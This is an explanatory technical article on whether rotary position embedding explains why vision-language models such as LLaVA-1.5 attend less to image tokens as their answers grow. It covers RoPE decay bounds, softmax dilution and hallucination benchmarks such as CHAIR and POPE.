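# Rotary position decay and the loss of attention to image tokens in vision-language models

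## How a language decoder reads an image

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as a series of vectors and answers in text. Many such models put the image near the start of the input and the words after it. As the text grows, attention to the image falls, and in long descriptions the objects that the model invents tend to appear late. One explanation is that rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method most current language models use to mark the position of each item in the input, weakens attention between items that are far apart, and each new word is farther from the image. This explanation is attractive partly because it suggests an easy fix, which is to number the parts of the image differently.

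### From picture to sequence

Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA-1.5, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The model has three parts. CLIP, a vision encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, turns the picture into vectors. The projector, a small two-layer network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, is called the decoder in this role, and it produces the answer. LLaVA-1.5 is old by the standards of the field, but its design is simple enough to follow by hand.

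The software resizes a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder outputs one vector per patch and the projector converts each vector, so the decoder receives 576 image tokens. A token is one item in the decoder's input, usually a word or a piece of a word. The number of image tokens varies by model. InternVL3.5 merges each two-by-two block of vectors and passes on 256 tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives a maximum of 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT, which encodes several views of one picture.

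A grid has two dimensions and the decoder's input has one, so the patches need an order. LLaVA-1.5 uses raster order, which goes row by row from top left to bottom right. *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the resulting numbers as a matrix. With 24 patches to a row, the top row runs from 0 to 23, the next from 24 to 47, and the bottom row from 552 to 575. Horizontally adjacent patches are one step apart in this order, and vertically adjacent ones are 24 steps apart. The last patch of one row directly precedes the first patch of the next, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture.

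In LLaVA-1.5, a system prompt comes before the image and the user's question comes after it (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *LLaVA-Mini*). The decoder then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

### Queries, keys and the causal mask

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that decoders still use. From each token's current vector the model computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key, divided by the square root of their length *d*, is the attention score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

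$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. Token *i* then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Because of the exponential, if one score drops by 1, that token's weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 relative to every other token's. A position encoding could therefore have a visible effect without lowering scores by much.

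Each of the decoder's stacked layers runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads. Within a head, a text token's image attention share is the sum of the weights it places on all the image tokens. *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) averages this share over all heads and layers to get one number for each step of the answer, which is convenient but hides any differences between layers.

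The sum in the formula stops at *i* because of causal masking. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The patches of an image at the front of the sequence therefore receive no information from the question. The model computes their keys and values before the answer begins, stores them, and uses the same ones for every answer token. So if a head gives the image less weight at answer token 500 than at answer token 1, the drop can come from a change in the query, the greater distance between query and patches, or the additional text sharing a total weight of one (softmax dilution).

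Distance affects attention scores only because designers add position information, since the dot product itself does not depend on where a token is. Without that information, if two patches swapped places but kept their vectors, a question token in the first layer would get the same result. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore call position information indispensable in *Beyond Sequential Distance*. (The causal mask does convey some order in deeper layers, because later tokens can attend to more tokens.) Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each input vector. RoPE instead rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to a position index, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the difference between their indices, which this section calls "distance" from here on. By default the index is the token's place in the sequence, but designers can assign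 it differently, and several remedies do so.

### Two distances that get mixed up

Papers on this subject use "long-term decay" for the effects of two separate distances, one from a given image patch to the question and the other from the whole image to the answer token being generated.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, number the patches from 1 to 576 and the question tokens from 577 onward. The distance from patch *p* to the *t*-th question token is therefore 576 + *t* − *p*. The first question token is 1 position from the bottom-right patch and 576 from the top-left patch. A system prompt before the image would shift every index equally and leave these distances unchanged. The distances are fixed once the user has written the prompt, however long the answer becomes.

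The distance from answer token *n* to patch *p* is 576 + *T* + *n* − *p*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the question and the markers around it. This distance grows by one with each answer token. If *T* is 20, the distance is 596 + *n* − *p*.

| Text token | Position index | Distance to bottom-right patch | Distance to top-left patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question token | 577 | 1 | 576 |
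| Answer token 1 | 597 | 21 | 596 |
| Answer token 500 | 1,096 | 520 | 1,095 |

(Strictly, the model predicts each answer token from the query of the token before it, so at the moment of prediction every distance in the last two rows is one smaller.)

Between answer token 1 and answer token 500, every patch gets 499 steps farther away. The bottom-right patch goes from 21 steps away to 520, about 25 times as far, while the top-left patch goes from 596 to 1,095, less than twice as far. At token 500, the bottom-right patch is still nearer than the top-left patch was at token 1. If distance alone made a model lose attention to the image over a long caption, there should be a comparable drop in attention across the picture at the first answer token. If the model can use the top-left patch well from 596 steps away, a distance of 520 steps is a poor explanation for losing the bottom-right one.

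Xing et al. and Zhao et al. study the distance from patch to question, while Chen et al. study the distance that grows during the answer. Zhao et al. describe the effect of the first as a fixed bias towards the lower right of the picture, and attribute it to the model's internal mechanism rather than to training. A remedy can address one distance without changing the other. For example, shuffling the patch numbers changes which patches are close to the question, but each new answer token still adds a step to the second distance.

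### How researchers count invented objects

Most of these papers try to reduce object hallucination, which means naming an object that is not in the image. The two most common tests for it involve the two distances in different ways.

CHAIR is the older. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed it for captions of images from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. A script picks out every mention of 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms so that "player", for example, counts as a person. It then checks each mention against the objects that human annotators outlined in the image or named in their own captions. Two scores come out, and lower is better for both:

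$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One example caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the caption's three objects is wrong, so CHAIR-I is 0.33, and CHAIR-S is 1 because the caption contains an error.

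A weakness of CHAIR-S is that longer captions have more chances to go wrong. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that when they asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64.3 to 90.7 and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Any remedy that shortens captions will therefore look good on this measure. Current practice, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), is to ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 new tokens, which produces answers long enough for the growing distance from the image tokens to matter.

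Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. It asks six questions about each of 500 images, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer to half the questions is yes. The absent objects are chosen in three ways. The random setting uses any object that is not in the picture, the popular setting uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting uses the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7, so an F1 in the high sixties is little evidence that a model can recognize objects. In Liu and colleagues' own evaluation, LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters scores 87.3 on the random setting and 84.2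 on the adversarial one.

Li and colleagues also reported that POPE scores hardly change when the question is reworded. But they tested this on the original LLaVA, which answered yes at least 95% of the time under the standard wording. Its score was already near the floor, so it would look stable under almost any wording.

The length of the answer matters more here. Liu and colleagues end each POPE question with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, so the model gives its yes or no at the first step of generation, when, as Yang and colleagues point out, there are no answer tokens yet. An ordinary POPE score can therefore show whether some patches are at a disadvantage because they are far from the question, but not whether attention fades over the course of an answer, unless the experimenter inserts extra text after the image. CHAIR captions involve both kinds of distance,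 so they can't be used to separate the effects.

### The hypothesis as a chain

Xing and colleagues were the first to connect RoPE with object hallucination, according to Zhao and colleagues, and *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) argues along similar lines. Applied to a growing answer, the argument has three links:

1. RoPE lowers the attention score between two tokens as the distance between them increases.
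2. Because of this, attention to the image falls as the text grows.
3. The lower attention causes the model to name objects that are not there.

Each step in this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Whether RoPE lowers scores depends on the queries and keys that a trained model produces as well as on the rotations. Even if RoPE does lower scores, attention to the image might fall for another reason. Chen and colleagues, who support the hypothesis, concede that softmax dilution accounts for part of the fall, and Yang and colleagues attribute it entirely to dilution.

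The step from attention to hallucination is the hardest to establish, because hallucinated objects have other well-documented causes. Li and colleagues found that in four early models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. Rohrbach and colleagues had already found that, among earlier captioning models, those that hallucinated most made the mistakes expected of a model that predicts words without using the image. These findings are compatible with the hypothesis, since learned associations could produce the wrong object once attention to the image has weakened. They also mean that finding hallucinations where attention is low does not show which caused which.

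A low share of attention on the image may not mean that the model is not using the image. Zhang and colleagues found that text tokens in LLaVA models attend to the image mostly in the early layers. In the deeper layers, over 80% of attention goes to the question and prompt, which by then carry visual information. Removing all the image tokens from a block of early layers in LLaVA-1.5 left the model unable to answer questions about pictures, while removing them from late layers made little difference. An answer token can therefore get visual information indirectly from the question tokens, whose distance from the image stays fixed as the answer gets longer. However, both benchmarks in that experiment call for short answers, and a 500-token caption may have to draw on the image tokens directly for details that the question did not single out.

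## How rotary encoding makes attention depend on distance

The first step in the argument is the claim that RoPE lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows. This claim is about a short formula, so readers can check much of it with trigonometry before looking inside a trained model.

### Rotating pairs of numbers

In a Llama model with seven billion parameters, the queries and keys of each attention head are lists of 128 numbers. RoPE comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It splits such a list into pairs, here 64 of them, and treats each pair as the coordinates of an arrow on a flat plane. If a token has position index $p$, RoPE turns its arrow number $i$ by the angle $p\theta_i$. It does this to queries and keys and leaves the values alone. The model does not learn the turning speeds, which follow a formula:

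$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, d/2 - 1$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list and $b$ is the RoPE base, which Su and colleagues set to 10,000. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per position and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. Each later pair turns about 13% more slowly than the one before it, and the slowest of the 64 takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

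The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that before any rotation the query's arrow is ahead of the key's arrow by an angle $\varphi_i$. RoPE turns the query's arrow by its own index times $\theta_i$ and the key's arrow by its own index times $\theta_i$. The angle between them therefore changes only by the difference of the two indices times $\theta_i$, and the lengths do not change at all. Writing $m$ for that difference, which is the distance, and adding up the pairs gives the attention score:

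$$s(m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos(m\theta_i + \varphi_i)$$

(Multi-axis RoPE, which gives an image token separate row and column indices, shares out the pairs among the axes and rotates them in the same way.)

At the distances that matter for images, the contribution of a fast pair is close to arbitrary, while that of a slow pair barely changes with distance. Take the top-left patch in LLaVA-1.5, which was 596 steps from the first answer token in the earlier example, and suppose that $\varphi_i$ is zero. The cosine for the fastest pair is 0.62 at distance 596, almost exactly 1 at distance 597 and 0.46 at distance 598. The cosine for the slowest pair is 0.998 at all three. How the contributions add up depends on the lengths $|q_i||k_i|$ and the offsets $\varphi_i$, which come from training.

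### The bound in the original paper

Su and colleagues supported long-term decay with an inequality. For each pair, let $h_i$ be the complex number with length $|q_i||k_i|$ and angle $\varphi_i$. Before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is the real part of the sum of all the $h_i e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_i}$ (the upright i is the imaginary unit). Let $S_j$ be the sum of the first $j$ rotations $e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_i}$ without the content. A standard rearrangement called Abel summation then gives

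$$\Big|\sum_i h_i e^{\mathrm{i}m\theta_i}\Big| \le \Big(\max_i |h_{i+1}-h_i|\Big) \sum_{j} |S_j|$$

where $h$ counts as zero after the last pair. The first factor on the right depends only on content and the second only on distance. When $m$ is small, the rotations in $S_j$ all point in similar directions and add up. As $m$ grows they spread around the circle and partly cancel, so the second factor tends to shrink. *RoFormer* plots the average of $|S_j|$ against distance and concludes that the inner product "will decay when the relative position increase".

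An upper bound that falls with distance does not imply that the attention score also falls, because the score can rise as long as it stays below the bound. The bound also limits the score's absolute value, not the score itself. When a negative score shrinks towards zero, it increases, and the token receives more weight after the softmax if the other scores are unchanged.

The plot stops at a distance of about 250, less than half the length of the image token sequence in LLaVA-1.5, and its values lie between roughly 8 and 20. The bound is the plotted value multiplied by the number of pairs. In the simplest case, where every $h_i$ equals 1, the score cannot exceed the number of pairs because no cosine exceeds 1. The bound is therefore roughly 8 to 20 times the highest possible score at any distance, so its decline does not constrain the score.

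Papers on vision-language models have nevertheless treated the bound on the attention score as the score itself. Chen and colleagues reproduce the bound and write that growing distance causes cancellation, "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay". *CoMemo* (2025), which proposes a separate memory for images, repeats the derivation in an appendix as a theoretical account of "remote decay". This mistake does not refute the hypothesis, because there is a better argument for decay.

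### When query and key are aligned

Suppose that in every pair the query and key arrows point the same way before rotation, so that all the offsets are zero, and that every pair contributes equally. The score at distance $m$, as a fraction of the score at distance zero, is then the plain average of the cosines:

$$r(m) = \frac{2}{d}\sum_i \cos(m\theta_i) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln m + 0.577}{\ln b}$$

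Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, derived the approximation while studying how language models read networks written out as text. The turning speeds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so an integral can replace the sum:

$$r(m) \approx \frac{1}{\ln b}\int_{1/b}^{1}\frac{\cos(m\theta)}{\theta}\,d\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Ci}(m)-\mathrm{Ci}(m/b)}{\ln b}$$

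Ci is the cosine integral. It is close to zero for large $x$ and to $\ln x + 0.577$ for small $x$, which gives the logarithm when $m$ is well above 1 and well below the base. Intuitively, pairs that have turned by much less than a radian contribute nearly their full amount, while pairs that have turned much further cancel one another. At distance 576 with base 10,000, about 45 of the 64 pairs have turned by more than a radian. *Beyond Real* (2025) calls this falling curve the "characteristic curve" of RoPE.

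| Distance | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 576 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1,088 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The score falls logarithmically with distance, so most of the loss happens at short distances. It has fallen by three-quarters when the distance equals the length of the LLaVA-1.5 image in tokens. Each doubling of the distance lowers the score by another 0.075 with a base of 10,000, or 0.05 with a base of a million. The drop between two distances therefore depends on their ratio rather than their difference.

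As the answer grows from token 1 to token 500 in the earlier example, the curve falls from 0.61 to 0.26 for the bottom-right patch, but only from 0.24 to 0.18 for the top-left patch, which was already far away. If the unrotated score were 4 for both patches, the bottom-right patch would lose about 1.4 points of score and keep a quarter of its weight relative to a token whose score had not changed. The top-left patch would keep over three-quarters. So if aligned queries and keys were the explanation, the loss over a long caption should be concentrated at the bottom of the picture. A single number for attention to the whole image cannot show where the loss occurs.

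The base also varies between models. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 10,000 for Llama-7B and Llama2-7B, 500,000 for Llama3-8B and 1,000,000 for a version of Mistral-7B. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama, so it uses the base of 10,000, which gives the steepest decay of the three. Results from LLaVA-1.5 may therefore overstate the effect in newer decoders.

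The smooth curve also leaves out considerable noise. Computing all 64 cosines with base 10,000 gives 0.23 at distance 576 and 0.35 at distance 579. The exact value rises more over those three steps than the smooth curve falls over the 512 steps from 576 to 1,088. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) explain why in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*. For any fixed query and key, the combined contribution of the fast pairs behaves like random noise over a long enough range of distances, with a mean near zero and a variance of about half the sum of the squared contributions. By distance 576, 24 of the 64 pairs have made more than three full turns, so for equal contributions the exact sum typically differs from the smooth curve by about 0.05. Much of this noise cancels across hundreds of patches, but it can outweigh the decay for any one patch.

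### Telling similar tokens from random ones

Men and colleagues derived the same sum of cosines from a different question. They asked how much better a matching token scores than an unrelated one. In their model the components of queries and keys are independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a "similar" token is one whose key equals the query plus a little noise with a mean of zero. The expected score of the similar token minus that of a random token is

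$$2\sigma^2 \sum_i \cos(m\theta_i)$$

Here, a matching token's advantage over a random one fades with distance. If the components average zero, a random token's expected score is zero at every distance, so only the matching token's expected score falls. In a picture, a query that matches the patches showing a dog would score them less and less above the patches of sky as distance grows. The model could therefore become worse at finding the right part of the image even if the image's share of attention fell only slightly.

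If the sum goes below zero, a random token should on average get more attention than a similar one. Men and colleagues computed the smallest base that prevents this up to a given distance. It is about 4,300 for a context of 1,000 tokens, 16,000 for 2,000, 27,000 for 4,000 and 640,000 for 32,000. A base of 10,000 therefore fails somewhere before distance 2,000. The smooth curve does not reach zero until about 5,600, but the sum oscillates around it and drops below zero earlier.

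Their experiments fit this reasonably well. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with various bases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, hardly changed with the base, but accuracy at retrieving a given sentence dropped sharply when the base was below the computed limit. They also trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

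The limit is not strict, however. Llama2-7B was widely used, although the limit rules out its combination of a base of 10,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens. Men and colleagues point out that information can travel farther through several layers than through one. The theorem also assumes that the key of a similar token resembles the query in every pair, but models compute queries and keys with separate matrices, so the two need not be similar.

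### Scores that do not fall

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, attack the assumption of alignment directly. They prove that for any query and any chosen distance $r$, some key has its highest score exactly at $r$. The proof is a construction. Copy the query and turn each of its arrows forward by $r\theta_i$ to make the key. The score at distance $m$ is then

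$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i |q_i|^2 \cos\big((m-r)\theta_i\big)$$

All the cosines equal 1 when $m = r$ and at no other whole-number distance. RoPE itself therefore allows a head to attend most strongly to tokens 576 positions back.

The score can also rise with distance without such fine tuning. Rotating every key arrow in the aligned case by 180 degrees changes the sign of each number in the table above. With base 10,000, the normalised score then rises from −0.61 at distance 21 to −0.18 at distance 1,088, so the more distant token gets more weight. In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, Shen, Yin and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice. Their experiments point to a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys as a possible reason why RoPE fails to maintain its decay beyond the length of the training texts.

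Barbero and colleagues also prove that if the components of the query and the key are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the expected score is zero at every distance, because rotating such a vector leaves its distribution unchanged. In their simulations, the score decayed with distance for vectors of all ones but not for Gaussian vectors. There was no clear trend even when they used a single fixed pair of random query and key vectors.

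The Gaussian result assumes that queries and keys are unrelated, which is about as unrealistic as assuming they are perfectly aligned, since a head with unrelated queries and keys would have learned nothing. *TriAttention* (2026) found that in most heads of the Qwen3-8B language model, the queries before rotation cluster tightly around a nonzero centre, and so do the keys. The paper measures tightness by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, a ratio that would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. The ratio was above 0.95 in about 90% of heads, whether the text was mathematics, code or chat.

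If queries and keys stay near their centres, the average query and the average key predict how scores depend on distance. *TriAttention* put these averages into the cosine formula and compared the predicted curve with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mean correlation over heads was above 0.5 in each of three models, which is far from perfect but substantial for a prediction that ignores what the individual tokens are. Some curves peaked at short distances and others at long ones, so trained heads differ in which distances they prefer. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise finds from the algebra alone that RoPE need not favour either recent or early tokens.

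Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the strongest defence of decay in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*. They prove that RoPE favours near tokens over far ones on average, provided that a ratio stays positive. This ratio compares the expected contribution of the cosine terms in the model with the plain sum of cosines from the aligned case. They sampled 1,000 pairs of positions up to 64,000 tokens apart in a trained model with seven billion parameters, and the ratio never fell below about 1.07. This is evidence that the average trained query and key are closer to the aligned case than to the Gaussian one.

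The theorem covers very different distances from those inside a caption. "Near" means more than one step and less than an eighth of the fourth root of the base, and "far" means beyond the base. With a base of 500,000, that compares tokens two or three steps away with tokens more than half a million steps away. With a base of 10,000, no whole number qualifies as near. A positive ratio also doesn't guarantee that the score falls steadily between near and far, because the ratio can vary with distance. An average over many heads may also hide a minority that attend well to distant tokens, and those heads could be the ones that matter for an image.

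### Slow pairs do the long-distance work

Unlike the aligned curve, trained models do not give every pair the same weight. Barbero and colleagues studied how Google's language model Gemma 7B uses its frequencies. A pair can add at most the product of its query and key arrow lengths to the score, so they measured those lengths in each layer, averaging over ten Shakespeare quotations and all 16 heads. The slow pairs had the longest arrows in every layer, while fast pairs were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers.

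A few heads relied almost entirely on the fast pairs, and these heads attended by position regardless of content. In the first layer, one head attended from each token to itself and another to the token just before. Fast rotation suits these patterns because a shift of one position is enough to break the alignment. Barbero and colleagues proved that one head without position encoding cannot produce either pattern. They suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, since their contribution stays nearly the same regardless of the matching token's position. Frequency use in Llama 3.1 8B looked similar.

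They then trained Gemma models with two billion parameters from scratch without rotating the slowest pairs. Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated lowered perplexity from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and made almost no difference on a set of instructions. The gain is tiny and the context was only 8,000 tokens, but the result gives no sign that these models needed the slow pairs' contribution to fade with distance.

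Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested which dimension pairs matter for finding distant information. They gave three language models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They then identified the heads that attended most from the question and answer back to the documents, and blanked out either the fastest-rotating or the slowest-rotating dimensions in those heads.

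| Dimensions blanked out (of 128) | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

Blanking out the fastest quarter of the dimensions lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, while blanking out the slowest quarter lowered it drastically. In Llama, the effect also depended on distance. When Chiang and Yogatama blanked out only the slowest 16 dimensions, accuracy fell from 60% to 14% if the answer was in the first document, the one farthest from the question, but rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, if it was in the last. Qwen did badly wherever the answer was. Chiang and Yogatama interpret their results to mean that RoPE wastes the fast dimensions, because the direction of those arrows is unpredictable when a model may have to look back any number of tokens.

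The equal-weights curve probably describes the wrong pairs for long-term decay. Suppose an aligned head uses only the slowest quarter of its 64 pairs and weights them equally. With a base of 10,000, it keeps 96% of its score at distance 576 and 86% at distance 1,088, compared with 25% and 18% on the equal-weights curve. Its score still falls by 10 percentage points over the course of an answer, slightly more than the 7 points on the equal-weights curve. With a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the same pairs turn so slowly that the head keeps more than 99.8% of its score at distance 1,088. Whether RoPE can account for fading attention to an image therefore depends heavily on the vision-language model's decoder, and a finding from LLaVA-1.5 may not hold in a model built on a recent decoder.

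### What happens over many layers

The analysis so far covers a single layer, but a decoder has dozens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the influence of each input token through a stack of attention layers. Causal masking works against decay because a later token can read an early token both directly and through tokens in between that have already absorbed some of its information. The number of indirect routes grows with each layer, and Wu and colleagues prove that without any position encoding, the first token's influence eventually outweighs that of all the others.

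To add RoPE, they simplified it to its slowest pair and assumed that queries and keys are nearly aligned. Within one layer, attention then falls with distance, roughly as

$$e^{-c\,m^2\theta^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the slowest turning speed and $c$ depends on the size of the queries and keys. This is a gentle decline. At a speed of 1/10,000 radian per token, the pair has turned by about 0.11 radian at distance 1,088 and has lost 0.6% of its contribution. Over several layers, the decline competes with the growing number of indirect routes. The result is a preferred distance at which influence peaks. More layers move the peak back towards the beginning of the input, and faster rotation moves it closer to the current token.

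They checked the direction of these effects in small networks of attention layers and a classifier, trained on sequences of eight items and eight labels. In the test, two identical items appeared at different positions, and only one was the correct source of the label. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly with every kind of encoding tried. RoPE weakened that tendency, but much less than an encoding that explicitly subtracts a penalty for distance did.

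On this account, an image near the front of the input should benefit from the mask, though less than the system prompt before it. The theorem also describes a network without skip connections. In a real decoder, these connections carry each token's own vector past the attention step, which should slow the drift towards the start. A low image attention share in late layers is compatible with this account, because image tokens can also influence the output indirectly, including through the question tokens.

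### What to measure between text queries and image keys

The experiments on trained models in this section all used text. In a vision-language model, the keys from image patches may cluster around a different centre from the keys of words, with different offsets from the text queries. Neither the aligned curve nor the Gaussian result determines whether their scores rise or fall with distance.

The direct approach is to record each head's text queries and image keys before rotation, over many pictures, and compute the lengths and offsets for every pair. The cosine formula then gives a predicted curve for each head. The curve needs to cover every distance that occurs in practice, up to about 1,100 in the earlier example. If the offsets are near zero and all pairs contribute about equally, the aligned curve applies. If the slow pairs dominate, the curve will be nearly flat in a model with a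 large base. Separate curves for patches that show the object being asked about and patches that do not would reveal the loss of discrimination that Men and colleagues predict.

Recorded vectors also allow a cleaner test, which keeps the query at answer token 500 and the image keys unchanged but recomputes the scores with the position indices from answer token 1. The content is the same, so any difference in the scores is the direct effect of rotation. Wu, Du and Peng built a similar diagnostic tool for text models, which reuses stored queries and keys to test whether a preference between two tokens persists when distance changes.

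The calculation should also include the scores of competing text tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The question, like the image, gets farther away with every answer token. If its scores fell by exactly as much as those of the image patches, the balance between question and image would not change, and the image would lose attention only to closer tokens. It also matters which heads show the effect, because a steep decline is harmless in a head that never attended much to the image.

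Recomputing scores from stored vectors doesn't show how a changed rotation affects later layers. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to rerun the whole model with the same words but different position indices, and check whether both the attention and the answer change.

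## Why attention to the image falls as the answer grows

Attention to the image falls as the answer grows, often by a large amount. The cause is harder to establish because each new answer token moves the image one position farther away, adds another token that can receive attention, and changes the query used to compute attention at the next step.

### How large the fall is

Yang and colleagues asked eight models with seven or eight billion parameters to write detailed captions of up to 512 tokens for 500 MSCOCO photographs, and recorded the image attention share at every step. They divided each caption into 20 equal parts and compared the first with the last. The share fell by between 53% (InternVL3) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of the models, and by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP.

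Attention to the image falls in nearly all heads. Between the first and last fifth of the caption, the image's share fell in 91.1% to 99.5% of all combinations of layer and head, depending on the model. *VAPOR* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four randomly chosen answers that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to reasoning questions about images and video. In those answers, 90.0% to 95.9% of heads gave the image less attention in the last quarter than in the first. High shares were rare throughout, with a head giving the image at least half its attention in at most 2.6% of cases.

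The percentages for different models are not strictly comparable, because the last twentieth of a long caption comes after more words than the last twentieth of a short one. LLaVA-OneVision's captions averaged 214 words and InternVL3's averaged 105, so length may explain part of the gap between 80% and 53%.

InstructBLIP is harder to explain. It compresses the picture into 32 tokens, while LLaVA-1.5 uses 576. Both have a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna decoder, and their captions are about equally long (92 and 84 words). If every token had the same weight and a 50-token prompt preceded a 120-token answer, the image attention share would fall by 59% with 32 image tokens and by 16% with 576. It actually fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by at least 53% in LLaVA-1.5. The aligned RoPE curve also predicts the wrong order. All 32 of InstructBLIP's image tokens start close to the answer, where the curve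 is steep, so they should lose more of their score than most of LLaVA-1.5's patches. Token counts and distances are therefore not enough to predict the fall, which depends on the scores that a trained model gives to its image and text tokens.

*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how attention is divided among the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far. As Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked on a mathematics problem, the image's share shrank and the answer's share grew. A text-reading task showed the same shift throughout the layers. These are single examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also kept a noticeable share of its attention on its default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which comes before the image and is therefore even farther from the answer. This shows that a token can be far away and still keep its attention, but it doesn't refute RoPE decay,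 because language models often attend to the first few tokens whatever they contain.

In reasoning answers, attention to the image rises briefly before it falls. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on four sets of image questions. The image's share of attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the generated text kept growing. The same decline appeared when they took only the highest share among the heads at each step, so it does not come from averaging over heads that never used the image.

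Attention to the image rises early in the answer, most likely because the queries change as the model moves from a few stock words to describing the image. Softmax dilution would instead lower attention from the first token, since each new token adds competition. RoPE decay would do the same if queries and keys are aligned, since each new token adds distance. If changing queries can raise attention to the image, they can also lower it later, when the model moves from reading a diagram to doing arithmetic.

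### A fixed total shared among more tokens

The dilution argument takes one line of algebra. Call the exponential of a token's attention score its mass. Let $V$ be the total mass of the image tokens and $T$ the total mass of the text tokens. The image attention share in one head is then

$$\frac{V}{V+T}$$

If the query stays the same, the image's share of attention must fall, because every new text token has positive mass and increases $T$ while $V$ does not change. But each answer token brings a new query, so the algebra alone does not determine how fast the share falls.

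Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, derive a rate from two assumptions. They assume that no image token's score exceeds some maximum $s_{\max}$. With $M$ image tokens, $V$ can then never exceed $\beta = M e^{s_{\max}}$. They also assume that the text stays relevant, in the sense that the average mass of the $t$ text tokens never drops below some positive number $\mu$. This makes $T$ at least $\mu t$. The share rises with $V$ and falls with $T$, so the largest possible $V$ and the smallest possible $T$ give an upper bound:

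$$\frac{V}{V+T} \le \frac{\beta}{\beta+\mu t}$$

Once $\mu t$ is much larger than $\beta$, the bound is close to $\beta/(\mu t)$, so doubling the amount of text roughly halves the bound. Attention to the image decays as $1/t$ in this sense.

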